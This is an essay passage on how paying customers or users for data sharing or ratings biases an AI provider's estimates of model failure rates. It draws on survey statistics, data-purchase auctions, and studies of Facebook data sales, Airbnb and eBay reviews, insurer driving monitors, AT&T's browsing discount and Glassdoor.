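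If both groups respond to the larger discount, it yields 6.8 million logs, which are about as informative as 881 randomly sampled conversations. If only the low-sensitivity group responds, it yields 5.75 million logs, which are about as informative as 179.

As with the million film logs, the standard margin of error for the 2.95 million logs would be misleadingly small, at about 0.01 percentage points. A competitor with four times as many conversations, the same kinds of customers and the same discount would get an equally wrong estimate with half the margin of error. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

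Data on a large fraction of a population can be worth no more than a small random sample. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data on half the population (about 115 million people, for American voters in 2016) would be worth at most 400 random observations. By the same formula, 90% coverage would be worth about 3,600 observations and 99% about 39,600.

This measure differs from the usual effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that Kish's version accounts for the precision lost from weighting observations unequally, but ignores any remaining selection bias. A provider could therefore report a Kish sample size in the millions for the same logs.

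Elections are a good test of the identity because the true result becomes known. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large academic survey and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would predict Trump's vote share only as well as a random sample of about 400.

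*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) reports that the problem persisted in 2024. The survey's respondents were selected to match American adults on characteristics such as gender and race, but Trump's supporters were still underrepresented. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, yet each was only as accurate as a random sample of between 12 and 22. California's sample of 4,035 was equivalent to a random sample of 13. Part of the error came from respondents who didn't vote, but a smaller bias remained after Chooi allowed for turnout.

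*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two 2021 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India with official records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for the smaller one, which had 2,700.

A provider can't calculate ρ from its shared logs, because R is 1 for all of them and it has no unshared conversations to compare them with. Chooi used the correlation from 2016 to adjust the 2024 survey and cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 percentage points to 5. That worked because the correlation had changed little between the two elections. AI providers have no equivalent of an election result to show them the true failure rate, so they have no past value of ρ to use unless they find another way to check the traffic that customers don't share.

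### Buying data when privacy costs differ

Computer scientists have studied how a buyer could pay for data without getting a biased sample. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2010) gives the example of an analyst who wants to know how many people in a hospital's database have an embarrassing condition. People with the condition may ask for more money for their records, so an analyst who saves money by buying the cheapest records could underestimate how common it is.

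Ghosh and Roth use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any published result, to measure how much privacy each person gives up. They prove that a buyer who wants a guaranteed level of accuracy has to buy a minimum amount of privacy from a minimum number of people, even if the buyer finds cheaper sellers.

The simplest way to avoid the bias is to approach fewer people and pay each of them more. Suppose a provider has 10,000 projects. The 70% with low sensitivity would share their data for a discount of just under $100 a month, and the rest would need just under $400. Offering everyone $100 brings in 7,000 projects for $700,000, but all of them are low-sensitivity, and the measured failure rate is 1%. For the same money, the provider could offer $400 to each of 1,750 randomly chosen projects. All of them would accept, and the measured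 rate would be about 2.2%. Lin similarly argues that putting representativeness ahead of quantity makes sense when a company doesn't know in advance how people will select themselves.

This plan pays $400 to many owners who would have taken $100. The provider can't avoid the waste by asking them what they would accept, because they would have a reason to exaggerate. Nor can it simply lower the price. Roth and Schoenebeck (2012), in *Conducting Truthful Surveys, Cheaply*, point out that any fixed payment below the highest cost in the population still leaves a biased sample. Their solution is to draw the price at random:

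1. The owner states the lowest discount they would accept.
2. The provider draws a discount at random from a set of prices fixed beforehand.
3. If the drawn discount is at least as high as the stated one, the owner shares and receives the drawn discount. Otherwise there is no deal.
4. The provider divides each contributor's result by the probability that the draw would reach that contributor's stated price. It then adds up the results and divides by the number of owners it approached.

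Owners have no reason to lie, because their answer doesn't affect how much they receive if they share. An owner who overstates their cost risks losing a deal they would have liked, and one who understates it risks having to accept a bad one.

The last step is inverse-probability weighting, which produces the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. It works because the provider set the odds of each offer. Suppose it draws $100 or $400 with equal probability. Among 100 projects, all 70 low-sensitivity owners share, along with about 15 of the 30 high-sensitivity owners. A simple average of these 85 gives a failure rate of 1.71%. But the high-sensitivity owners had a 50% chance of getting an offer they would accept, so each one who shared counts twice. The estimate is then (70 × 1% + 30 × 5%) / 100 = 2.2%, which is the true rate.

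The provider pays $23,500 for these 100 projects instead of the $40,000 it would have paid by offering everyone $400. The data also include fewer medical products, and an odd result from one of them now counts double. In this example, if the provider checks one conversation per project, a fixed budget gives about the same precision under either plan.

*Optimal Data Acquisition for Statistical Estimation* (Chen, Immorlica and colleagues, 2017) works out which prices and probabilities give the most precise estimate for a given budget, assuming the worst possible relationship between people's costs and their data. In one example, a health agency wants to know a population's average weight. Half the people would step on a scale for free, a quarter would need $4 and a quarter would need $8. The agency can spend an average of $7 per person, so it can't offer everyone $8.

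The best plan lets people choose between being weighed for $7.20 and taking an 80% chance of being weighed for $8. People with costs of $0 or $4 choose the certain $7.20. People with a cost of $8 would lose money on that option, so they take the gamble, and the agency multiplies their recorded weights by 1.25. The agency spends an average of exactly $7 per person.

With a small enough budget, the best plan buys each person's data with a probability inversely proportional to the square root of their adjusted cost, which accounts for the extra the buyer pays because it can't see costs directly. Someone whose adjusted cost is four times as high is half as likely to contribute. With a larger budget, the plan uses the same probability for everyone below a certain cost and reduces it only for the most reluctant people. It never reduces anyone's probability to zero, which *Prior-free Data Acquisition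 for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (2018) also requires for an unbiased estimate.

### What random prices require

An AI provider would struggle to meet that requirement. Customers with zero data retention can't join OpenAI's or Anthropic's offers at any price, and a medical firm may have no legal way to share its patients' conversations. Some individuals also refused to share at any price in Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment. Random discounts can correct for customers who need a large discount to share, but not for those who wouldn't share at any discount in the set.

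Roth and Schoenebeck, and Chen and colleagues, also assume that the buyer already knows how costs are distributed across the population, but not which people have high costs or how costs relate to the data. Chen and colleagues suggest that a buyer who doesn't know the distribution could spend part of its budget learning it.

Both papers assume that people can't falsify their data. Shared logs partly satisfy this condition, since the provider's own model produced the answers. But an owner can move awkward conversations to an unshared project before collecting the discount. Ratings are easier to fake, because a user can click thumbs-up without reading the answer.

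The theory also assumes that the offer doesn't change the data. A person's weight doesn't change because an agency offers $8 to record it, but free tokens may lead a developer to run experiments they wouldn't have paid for. Random discounts wouldn't correct for that change in the traffic. They also wouldn't work as planned if owners took a high offer as a sign that sharing was dangerous.

The price a customer asks for their data can also reveal private information. Ghosh and Roth give the example of a woman who visits a cancer specialist and then asks much more for her medical data. An observer could guess why without seeing her records. Ghosh and Roth prove that no scheme that asks people to state their costs can produce a useful estimate if the buyer must compensate them for this kind of leak and their costs can be related to the data in any way. If a medical firm suddenly raised its price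 from $400 to $5,000, the provider might likewise suspect a serious failure, even if the firm never shared a log.

Finally, customers might object to paying different prices for the same service because of a random draw. The rule that a discount for an individual Californian must be reasonably related to the value of their data could also make it hard to justify paying one person four times as much as another for similar conversations. OpenAI, xAI and OpenRouter have all published set rates instead. With a set rate, a provider has to estimate the participation probabilities from what it knows about its customers.

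## Experiments that vary the payment or the way the offer is made

A provider could test whether a larger discount would bring in the medical firms by offering $100 to a random half of its customers and $200 to the rest, then comparing the data from each group. Because the provider assigns the offers at random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, including how often the model fails for them. With enough customers, any large difference in the data must come from the offer.

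In the earlier example of 1,000 projects, 29.5% of owners share at the small discount, and their failure rate is 1.20%. If both groups respond to the larger discount, 68% share and the rate is 1.71%. The owners who share for $200 include those who would have shared for $100, so the provider can subtract them:

(68 × 1.71% − 29.5 × 1.20%) / (68 − 29.5) = 2.1%

This is the failure rate among owners who needed the extra $100 to join, and the provider can calculate it without identifying them. If the provider had instead raised the discount for everyone, it would have seen who joined afterwards, but some of them might have joined anyway, and a new model released that month might have changed the failure rate.

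Survey researchers can use the same subtraction to compare willing respondents with reluctant ones. They randomly offer people either $5 or $50 to complete the same questionnaire. If the $50 group gives different answers, the reluctant people probably differ from the willing ones. If the answers match, the higher payment has probably attracted more people of the same kind. In that case participation has risen but the bias remains, because the people who refused both payments may still be different.

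The subtraction also assumes that money changes only who takes part, not what they do with the model. To check this, the provider could offer everyone $100, then give a random half of those who accept a surprise $100 more. Both halves agreed to the same terms, so a difference between their logs would show that the extra money had changed their behaviour.

### Random defaults and price lists

Lin and Strulov-Shlain ran the largest of the experiments on selling data. In early 2022 they asked 5,028 American Facebook users what they would charge to share five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers: their profile page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and answers to the study's survey.

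For each kind of data, participants said yes or no to a list of prices and then typed the lowest amount they would take. They could also say they wouldn't share at any price. Each participant had a 2% chance of having to carry out one of these choices. A computer drew a price between $0 and $95, and if it was at least as high as the participant's stated minimum, the participant downloaded the data, sent it in and was paid the drawn price. As with Roth and Schoenebeck's random prices, participants had no reason to misstate their minimum.

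The researchers randomised two features of the screen. On some lists "yes" was already selected for every price, on others "no" was, and on the rest participants had to choose for themselves. The prices ran from $0 to $50 on some lists and from $50 to $100 on others. This range had no effect on the price the computer would draw, and the researchers told participants so.

In the 2025 version of their paper, published in *Marketing Science*, Lin and Strulov-Shlain found that people asked for 22% less when "yes" was already selected than when "no" was, and 37% less when they saw the lower price list.

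The lower list reduced the price most people would accept, but it also led more people to refuse to sell at any price. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's July 2024 version, 21.2% of people who saw the lower list refused, compared with 15.5% of those who saw the higher one. The low prices may have offended some participants. Others may have wanted far more than any price on the list and chosen "not at any price" to avoid working out a figure.

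Refusal rates depended heavily on the kind of data. Only 7% of participants wouldn't sell their survey answers at any price, but 31.7% wouldn't sell their list of friends and followers, and 3.7% refused to sell anything. This may be partly because a list of friends describes other people as well as its owner. The medical chatbot's logs also describe people other than the user.

Younger, poorer and less educated participants asked for less money on average and tended to respond more to how the researchers presented the choice. When the same people differ in both ways, the most persuasive screen can worsen the bias.

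The price list seems to cause most of this pattern. The correlation between how much people usually asked for and how strongly the price list affected them was −0.46, so the list had the most effect on people who asked for little. For the preselected answer, the correlation was −0.04, which is close to zero. This matters for AI services because several of them switch sharing on by default but few show customers a list of prices. The experiment gives less reason to worry that a default alone skews the data toward people who value privacy least.

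### Giving up some data for a better sample

The experiment had six versions of the screen, one for each combination of three defaults and two price ranges. Lin and Strulov-Shlain used the answers to work out who would have shared under each version at every whole-dollar price from $25 to $90. They measured bias as how much the people who would share differed from all participants in characteristics such as income, age and education.

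The low price list with "yes" selected always collected the most data, but the least biased screen depended on the price. In the 2023 draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain report that moving from the screen that collected the most data to the least biased one cut bias by 46.5% on average and volume by only 7.7%. The reduction in bias varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 25.2 percentage points. Letting the company show different screens to different kinds of people cut bias by 71.4% and volume by 9.0%.

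In the 2024 version, each 1% of data volume given up reduced bias by 4.76% at the median. Lin and Strulov-Shlain calculate that a company should switch to the less biased screen if it values a 10% cut in bias more than a 0.36% increase in volume. This threshold is low partly because a company that collects data from fewer people also pays fewer people.

Paying more usually helped too. With the most persuasive screen, a 1% rise in price typically brought in 0.78% more people and cut bias by 1.38%. At high prices, the screen that collected the most data was often also the least biased, since few people were left out. These results are closer to the version of the 1,000-project example in which both groups respond to a larger discount.

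But Lin and Strulov-Shlain measured only whether the sharers resembled everyone else in background. A sample can match the population in age and income and still give the wrong failure rate if the data are missing not at random.

Lin and Strulov-Shlain's own sample was also self-selected. Some participants came from Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, and the rest answered a Facebook advertisement that didn't mention privacy. The advertisement reached 158,453 users, and 2,008 of them finished the study. People who ignore requests from strangers may well ask for more money for their data, so the true share of refusals could be higher. The researchers present the experiment as evidence that the trade-off exists and warn that the figures may not hold elsewhere.

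### Separating dislike from fear

Researchers who study refusals usually can't see the withheld data. Lin solved this by having participants answer survey questions about themselves before they decided whether to share each answer with a company. Lin could therefore compare the answers of people who shared with those of people who refused.

Lin also varied the payment for sharing and how much participants stood to gain or lose from what their answers revealed. If nothing depends on the answer, a person who turns down money to keep it private must dislike disclosure itself. If the answer affects their reward, any additional reluctance reflects fear of the consequences. Because the payments varied, Lin could measure both kinds of reluctance in dollars.

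On average, people's dislike of disclosure was worth $0.14 to $2.37 per answer, depending on the question. At the 95th percentile, it was worth $2.19 to $5.08. Lin estimates that a company would have to pay each person as much as $29.72 to get a representative set of full profiles. A company that budgeted for the average person would miss the people who dislike disclosure most.

Participants' fears roughly matched what they would actually have lost by sharing. However, Lin had explained in plain language how the company would use the answers. A customer deciding whether to let an AI company train on its traffic has much less information.

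Lin's 2020 version contains a formula for when fear of the consequences decides who holds back. Call the dislike of disclosure c and the expected loss t, with standard deviations σc and σt and a correlation of ρ. The total cost of sharing is c + t. People with more to lose have higher total costs, on average, if the covariance of c + t with t is positive. That covariance is ρσcσt + σt², which is positive when:

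ρ + σt / σc > 0

If dislike varies by $2 from person to person and expected losses vary by $1, the ratio is 0.5. People with the most to lose will then hold back, unless ρ is below −0.5. Below −0.5, people with the least to lose hold back instead, because they dislike disclosure so much more than everyone else. This explains why high earners in the experiment tended to withhold their incomes.

Lin then simulated two corrections for a company that uses personal data to set discounts. One was to pay more to a small random sample of customers. This worked well when the company used the data to train one model for all its customers, because each person's data improved the predictions for everyone else. It did little when the company wanted a profile of each customer, because one customer's profile can't replace another's.

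The other correction was to keep the refusers in the model and tag them as refusers. The model could then estimate how refusers differed from sharers, which removed the bias in the discounts. But the discounts didn't become much more precise, because refusers differed from one another more than they differed, on average, from sharers.

An AI company could copy the random sample more easily than the tag. The tag works only if the company can observe some of the outcomes it wants to predict for customers who refuse to share data. A shop can see whether a customer who withheld their income later bought something. An AI company can see that a customer refused to share and how many tokens they used, but without the conversations it can't see how often the model answered them incorrectly.

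### Paying for reviews on Airbnb

With explicit feedback, payment can affect the verdict people give as well as whether they give one. Researchers have studied this mainly in online shopping and travel, where ratings from one to five stars serve roughly the same purpose as a thumbs-up.

*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes the largest experiment, which Airbnb ran between 2014 and 2016 on about 655,000 homes that had no reviews. Airbnb sent a reminder to guests who hadn't left a review about eight or nine days after checking out. For a randomly chosen half of the homes, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon in return for a review, whether good or bad.

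The coupon raised the review rate from 24.17% to 37.01% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 stars to 4.41. The subtraction from the start of this section gives the average rating from guests who reviewed only because of the coupon:

(37.01 × 4.41 − 24.17 × 4.48) / (37.01 − 24.17) = 4.28 stars

The coupon brought in reviews from guests whose stays had been more mediocre than those of guests who reviewed without payment, so the unpaid reviews had made the homes look better than they were. This interpretation assumes that the coupon didn't change the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway. Among reviews with the same number of stars, the text was about equally positive with and without the coupon, which fits that assumption but doesn't prove it.

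Most guests ignored the coupon. If they would also have given 4.28 stars on average, the true average for all the guests who got a reminder was 4.33, and the coupon removed a little under half of the bias. It probably removed less, because the guests who left no review probably had many of the worst stays. Even among guests offered $25, those who had complained to Airbnb's customer service were less likely to leave a review.

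By raising participation, the coupon made the ratings more accurate, but it probably also skewed the sample towards budget travel. The reviews it added were of cheaper trips than the volunteers' reviews, and the guests who still hadn't reviewed had taken more expensive trips than those who had. A flat $25 means more to someone who has spent $100 than to someone who has spent $2,000. OpenAI's capped allowance of free tokens could have a similar effect, since it is worth relatively little to large customers.

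The less biased reviews didn't help Airbnb's guests choose better. Homes in the coupon group got slightly more bookings for a while but no more booked nights, and later guests were, if anything, a little less satisfied. Most of the homes would soon have received a review from someone else anyway. Airbnb also displayed star ratings only after a home had three, and it rounded the average to the nearest half star, so a slightly lower first rating usually didn't change what guests saw.

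Airbnb also tested a change to its review system that involved no payment. Guests and hosts could originally read each other's reviews as soon as they appeared, so a guest who complained risked a bad review in return. The new system hid both reviews until each side had written one or the deadline had passed. *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems* (Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz, 2021) found that this led to more reviews and lower ratings. The change affected who left reviews, because curiosity about the hidden review brought in more people, and what they wrote, because they were less inclined to retaliate or return a favour.

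### Paying customers to rate the company that pays them

Airbnb paid guests to review homes that belonged to hosts. Customers who are paid by the seller they are reviewing, rather than by a platform, may feel that they owe the seller something.

Cabral and Li (2012), in *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, sold about 200 memory sticks on eBay. Some listings offered $1 or $2 back for "honest feedback", and others offered nothing. A stick sold for $3.82 on average, so $2 was more than half the price. Cabral and Li mailed some sticks at once and waited two weeks to mail others, to give those buyers a reason to complain.

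Buyers whose sticks arrived quickly left only positive feedback, with or without a rebate. The rebate's effect on verdicts could appear only in the slow sales:

| Slow sales | No rebate | $1 rebate | $2 rebate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Left feedback | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Positive | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Neutral or negative | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The rebate raised the share of buyers who left feedback from 60% to about 75%, but complaints fell from 5 among 20 buyers to 1 among 15. If the rebate had only added satisfied buyers who wouldn't otherwise have replied, praise would have risen and complaints would have stayed the same. Some unhappy buyers apparently softened their feedback or didn't leave any, so the payment changed both who replied and what they said.

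These numbers are so small that the gap could easily be due to chance. Cabral and Li also ran the $1 and $2 slow sales months apart and from different seller accounts, because so many buyers had complained to eBay about the slow postage that one account stopped operating. The later journal version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* reports that rebates significantly reduced negative feedback after slow shipping but barely increased the amount of feedback. This suggests that the effect on what buyers said is better supported than the effect on how much feedback they left.

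*Incentives Increase Relative Positivity of Review Content and Enjoyment of Review Writing* (Woolley and Sharif, 2021) reports a series of controlled experiments in which people who received an incentive wrote reviews with more positive emotion relative to negative emotion than people who didn't. The reviews covered videos, consumer goods, service providers and other subjects. Two language-analysis programs and human judges all measured the tone, according to Cornell Chronicle's *Incentivized product reviews positive to a fault*. The study's title suggests that the reviews were more positive because people enjoyed writing them more when they were paid.

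Incentives also seem to have a weaker effect when they aren't directly tied to writing the review. This finding comes from *Incentive product reviews are you positive for disability*, a badly garbled Florida News Times repost of the university's news story, which describes seven experiments. If the report is right, an AI company that gave free tokens for each rating would distort the ratings more than one that gave a general discount and asked for ratings separately.

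Payment can also drive volunteers away. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* compares reviews on a site that suddenly began paying its reviewers with Amazon's reviews over the same period. Reviews on the paying site became more positive and their quality fell. Existing reviewers took part less, while new ones wrote disproportionately about products that already had high ratings. This wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else may have changed at the same time. But it casts doubt on the assumption that nobody drops out when the payment rises, which both the 1,000-project example and the subtraction at the start of this section rely on.

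Paying for feedback doesn't always shift it in one direction. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* finds that paid ratings on the employer-review site Glassdoor were less extreme than voluntary ones.

### Which results apply to organisations that share AI traffic

The method applies with few changes. A provider could randomise its discounts across organisations and estimate the failure rate of those that needed a larger discount. Its estimate would be less precise than those from the consumer experiments, because its logs may come from only a few hundred decisions. Lin and Strulov-Shlain's experiment had 5,028 people making separate decisions, and Airbnb's had hundreds of thousands of homes.

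The prices in Lin's study don't apply to the medical chatbot, because its owner would be selling other people's conversations every month, while Lin's participants sold a few facts about themselves once, for a few dollars. Lin and Strulov-Shlain's finding that higher prices usually reduced bias may not hold in medicine or law, because no price releases an organisation from a duty of confidentiality.

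Defaults and wording probably affect a company whose lawyers read the terms less than a person filling in a form. They could strongly affect freelance programmers and hobbyists, who decide alone and quickly, as the Facebook users did. If so, a persuasive screen would add many small projects to the data but few from large organisations. None of these experiments tested that, and the finding about younger and poorer people has no obvious equivalent among companies.

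The experiments on selling data also don't measure how people change their behaviour when observed. A Facebook user who agreed to sell last year's posts had already written them, and Lin's participants had already answered the survey. An organisation that accepts a discount produces its logs afterwards, when its staff may know they are being recorded and may behave differently. A provider should therefore expect error beyond the selection that Lin and Strulov-Shlain measured.

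For explicit feedback, the eBay result is the closer parallel, because an AI company that pays for ratings is usually paying people to rate its own product. Customers who have just received free credits may rate it too generously. But they have less reason to be grateful for a contractual discount than for a gift, and the employee who clicks thumbs-down at a large company may not know about the discount. A provider can also remove the incentive to flatter by paying specifically for reports of problems, as OpenAI did with its 2022 feedback contest.

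Customers' gratitude is less likely to distort shared logs, because a log records what the model answered regardless of how the customer feels about the provider. But someone still has to notice an error such as a wrong dose, and if the provider uses contributors' ratings to decide which logs to read, polite ratings could hide it.

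## How schemes outside AI that trade data for price or access have worked

Car insurers have evidence on whether people act differently once a company starts recording them, which the experiments on selling data couldn't show. Some insurers give drivers a discount for carrying a tracking device. Drivers file claims after accidents whether or not they carry one, so an insurer can compare customers who accepted monitoring with customers who refused it. AI companies have no comparable record for customers who refuse data collection.

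### Drivers who let their insurer monitor them

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied the first major programme of this kind in the United States, using data on more than 1 million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The unnamed insurer invited new customers to plug a small device into their car for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and hard braking, and the insurer sent drivers reminders when they did something that would count against them.

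Drivers who agreed to be monitored got an immediate discount averaging 4.6%. The insurer then turned the recordings into a score and used it to set later premiums. The average monitored driver got about 7% off at renewal, but a bad score could raise the price.

Only about 10% to 20% of drivers completed the programme, depending on the state and year. Of those who started, 27% dropped out, nearly all of them during a two-month grace period when the insurer told them what renewal discount to expect and they could leave without a penalty.

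These dropouts made only 4% fewer claims than the drivers who had refused monitoring from the start. Drivers who finished made 22% fewer claims than unmonitored drivers in the six months after the device came out. The preview probably made the finishers a more select group, since people who disliked their results could leave. Customers who left an AI offer after seeing alarming answers would make the remaining group more select in the same way.

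### Separating selection from behaviour change

Monitored drivers might make fewer claims because they are better drivers or because they drive more carefully with the device in the car. Jin and Vasserman separated the two by following the same people after the monitoring ended. Their simplest comparison covers drivers who stayed with the insurer for 18 months:

| Claims per 1,000 drivers in six months | First six months, with devices in monitored cars | Next 12 months, with no devices |
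|---|---|---|
| Monitored drivers | 32 | 39 |
| Unmonitored drivers | 45 | 44 |
| Gap | 13 | 5 |

Nobody has a device in the later period, so the gap of 5 claims reflects a lasting difference between the two groups. This is advantageous selection, in which people who accept monitoring are better risks than those who refuse. The other 8 claims in the first period's gap disappear once the devices are gone, so they reflect behaviour change. After Jin and Vasserman adjusted for what the insurer already knew, such as age, car and accident record, the first-period gap was 14 claims, and behaviour change accounted for 9 of them (64%).

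After adjustment, monitored drivers made 23% fewer claims during monitoring than afterwards. The device was in the car for only 142 days on average, so Jin and Vasserman estimate a reduction of about 30% for a driver monitored for the full six months.

The size of the lasting difference is less certain. The 5 claims in the table amount to 11%, while the direct comparison of claims after monitoring gives 22% and Jin and Vasserman's full model of drivers' choices gives 21%. These calculations cover different groups of drivers, which may partly explain why the results differ.

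The method also assumes that monitoring doesn't permanently improve people's driving. If it did, some of the later gap would come from learning. Jin and Vasserman looked for this using drivers' earlier speeding records and found no clear sign of it.

If the insurer had treated its monitored drivers as typical of all its customers, it would have estimated 32 claims per 1,000 drivers. If 15% of customers were monitored, the true rate without devices would be about 43, so the estimate would be a quarter too low. Selection would explain only about 4 of the 11 claims missing from the estimate. Signing up more drivers would reduce the error from selection, but the insurer would still be measuring how people drive when they know they are being monitored.

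The monitored group still included many bad drivers. Its best-scoring fifth made 60% fewer claims afterwards than unmonitored drivers, but its worst-scoring fifth made 40% more. The insurer could therefore learn what dangerous driving looks like from a group safer than average, much as an AI company can train a classifier on a skewed sample.

### Which habits changed

Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), in *Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking*, used daily recordings from a major US insurer to study how monitored drivers changed their driving. Their data come from more than 100,000 new customers who asked for a quote between March 2012 and November 2014. After six months, drivers braked hard 21% less often than when they started, but they drove as many miles as before.

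Drivers presumably find it easier to brake gently than to give up a commute. Users of a monitored AI service might similarly stop typing crude questions but keep asking for the help they need at work. If so, changes in behaviour would distort some measurements much more than others.

Soleymanian and colleagues had no recordings from before drivers installed the device, so they couldn't measure any change on the first day. The full effect on braking may have been larger than 21%.

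They also found that younger drivers were more likely to join. But Jin and Vasserman estimate that older drivers mind monitoring less. Both findings could be right, because young drivers usually pay more for insurance and so gain more from a percentage discount. The insurer in the 2017 study also never raised anyone's premium for bad driving it recorded, which made joining less risky. The drivers who join could therefore be disproportionately young and, within each age group, disproportionately careful.

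### Why most drivers refused

Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average driver would need to gain $93 to accept monitoring. This figure comes from a model of drivers' choices in three Midwestern states and covers everything that put people off, including the loss of privacy, the effort of driving carefully and the bother of making another decision. They can't separate these factors. Safer drivers minded monitoring less, on average, and they also expected better scores, so they had two reasons to join.

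This cost also helps explain why so many people could refuse to share their data without paying a higher price. In theory, when low-risk people share their data, the price can rise for those who refuse, which pushes more of them to share. Suppose three drivers cost an insurer $400, $500 and $600 a year and it charges each of them $500. The safest driver shares their data and gets a price of $400. The insurer now knows that the other two cost $550 on average and charges them that. The $500 driver can save $50 by sharing, so they share too, and the last driver pays $600 whether they share or not.

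If sharing costs each driver $93, the safest driver still joins to save $100. The second-safest won't join to save $50, so the process stops there. The drivers who refuse are then a mixed group, and the insurer can infer only a little from a refusal about how someone drives.

Competition also limited how much the insurer could charge drivers who refused monitoring, since they could move to a rival. The insurer didn't raise their prices at all, partly because state regulators disliked increases. Jin and Vasserman calculate that its most profitable policy would have been to charge refusers only 2.7% more and give drivers who joined an opening discount of 22.1%, nearly five times the actual discount. That policy would have raised the monitored share of the whole market, including rivals' customers, from 3.0% to 4.4%.

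Jin and Vasserman estimate that the programme still raised the insurer's profit by about 24%, because the insurer could offer good drivers a price that rivals without the recordings wouldn't match. If a law had forced it to share the recordings with those rivals, it would have had less reason to pay for them, and its best opening discount would have been 8.3%.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

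The insurer based premiums on the driving data, so a careful driver could expect years of lower premiums, while a reckless one could expect a small discount or a surcharge. The AI discounts described earlier don't depend on what the data show.

The main reason safe drivers chose monitoring therefore doesn't apply to these AI offers. Fear of exposure and duties of confidentiality still affect who shares data. The insurance study can't show which of these matters more, so it doesn't establish that AI contributors have safer products than other customers.

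The 30% fall in claims doesn't transfer directly to chatbots either. Drivers wanted a good score, and Jin and Vasserman couldn't separate that motive from the effect of just knowing about the device. A chatbot user has no score to improve. Jin and Vasserman also limited their data to policies with one driver and one car, so that the person who accepted the discount was also the driver. When the film chatbot's owner accepts free tokens, the users get none of them and may never read the notice about data sharing.

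An AI provider could make its offer more like insurance by giving larger discounts to customers with fewer harmful conversations. This would probably attract safer customers and encourage them to keep risky projects out of the shared data. The data would then contain fewer harmful conversations, which would make the provider's estimate of how often its model causes harm less accurate.

### A discount for web browsing data

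The telecoms company AT&T ran a scheme closer to the AI offers, because its discount didn't depend on what AT&T learned about the customer. In 2013 it launched GigaPower, a fast internet service, in Austin, Texas. Customers paid $70 a month if they let AT&T track their browsing, or $99 if they didn't, according to Next TV's *AT&T to Drop ‘Internet Preferences’ Program for GigaPower*.

AT&T recorded which pages customers visited, how long they stayed, which links they followed and what they searched for, and used this to choose advertisements. Channel Futures' *AT&T GigaPower Internet Service Trades User Privacy for Low Cost* reports that private-browsing settings had no effect on the tracking. The discount was $29 regardless of what a customer browsed, so someone who looked up symptoms of an embarrassing illness had more reason to refuse it than someone who read only football news.

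The subscriber presumably decided for everyone who used the connection, including children and guests, much as an administrator decides for a company's staff when enrolling them in an AI programme.

Refusing AT&T's tracking cost GigaPower customers $348 a year, almost four times the average cost that Jin and Vasserman estimated for monitored driving. If people disliked the two kinds of tracking equally, most GigaPower customers would have accepted. But browsing can reveal far more about someone than braking does, and AT&T doesn't appear to have published a comparison of customers who accepted and those who refused. The scheme therefore shows what a company was willing to offer, but not how the offer skewed its data.

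AT&T closed the scheme in autumn 2016, saying it wanted to simplify its offering, and gave all its GigaPower customers the lower price. It also stopped collecting the data, according to the Benton Institute's *AT&T to end targeted ads program, give all users lowest available price*. *Here's Why AT&T Internet Customers Won't Pay Extra for Privacy Anymore* (Pressman, 2016) described the programme as controversial and called the $29 an extra charge for refusing tracking, whereas AT&T had presented the $70 plan as its best price. An AI provider that raised its data-sharing discount enough to win over reluctant customers could also be accused of charging for privacy.

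### Reviews in return for access

The employer-review site Glassdoor rewards contributors with access instead of money. Visitors can view three items, such as reviews or salary reports. To see more, they must contribute a review or other information, such as their own salary.

*Give to Get* (Chamberlain, 2017) analysed more than 116,000 reviews from 2013 to 2016. Users who had faced the give-to-get rule were less likely to give an extreme rating than similar users who hadn't. One-star ratings were 3.6 percentage points less common and five-star ratings 2.1 points less common, while three- and four-star ratings were more common.

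*Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) is a larger study, covering 188,623 reviews from the same years. It also found fewer extreme ratings among reviews that people wrote to get access, but the difference was mostly in five-star ratings. Voluntary reviews were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 percentage points more likely to give one. Chamberlain worked for Glassdoor, as did two of the four researchers on this study.

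The two analyses disagree on whether the rule raised or lowered the average rating. Chamberlain's figures imply that it raised the average by about 0.06 stars, while Marinescu and colleagues found that reviews written under the rule were 0.035 stars lower than voluntary ones. Both differences are tiny, but small shifts changed some industry rankings. Consulting ranked above advertising and marketing in the reviews written for access, but below it in the voluntary ones.

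Some reviews counted as voluntary came from people who had met the rule on an earlier visit and later returned to contribute. This overlap would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Ratings with fewer extremes aren't necessarily more accurate. Suppose half of a company's staff are managers who are treated well and would give it five stars, and half are cleaners who are treated badly and would give it one. A page of three-star reviews would misrepresent both groups. Visitors who only want to look up a salary may also click the middle of the scale to get past the request for a review. A chatbot that required a rating before showing its next answer could collect similarly careless clicks.

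### Comparing volunteers with people who had to answer

Glassdoor's records can't show which reviews are more accurate, because nobody knows what the employees who didn't post reviews think. Marinescu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 639 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. Participants got 20 cents for a five-minute survey. Some had to rate their main employer to be paid, and none of them dropped out. The others could skip the rating and still be paid.

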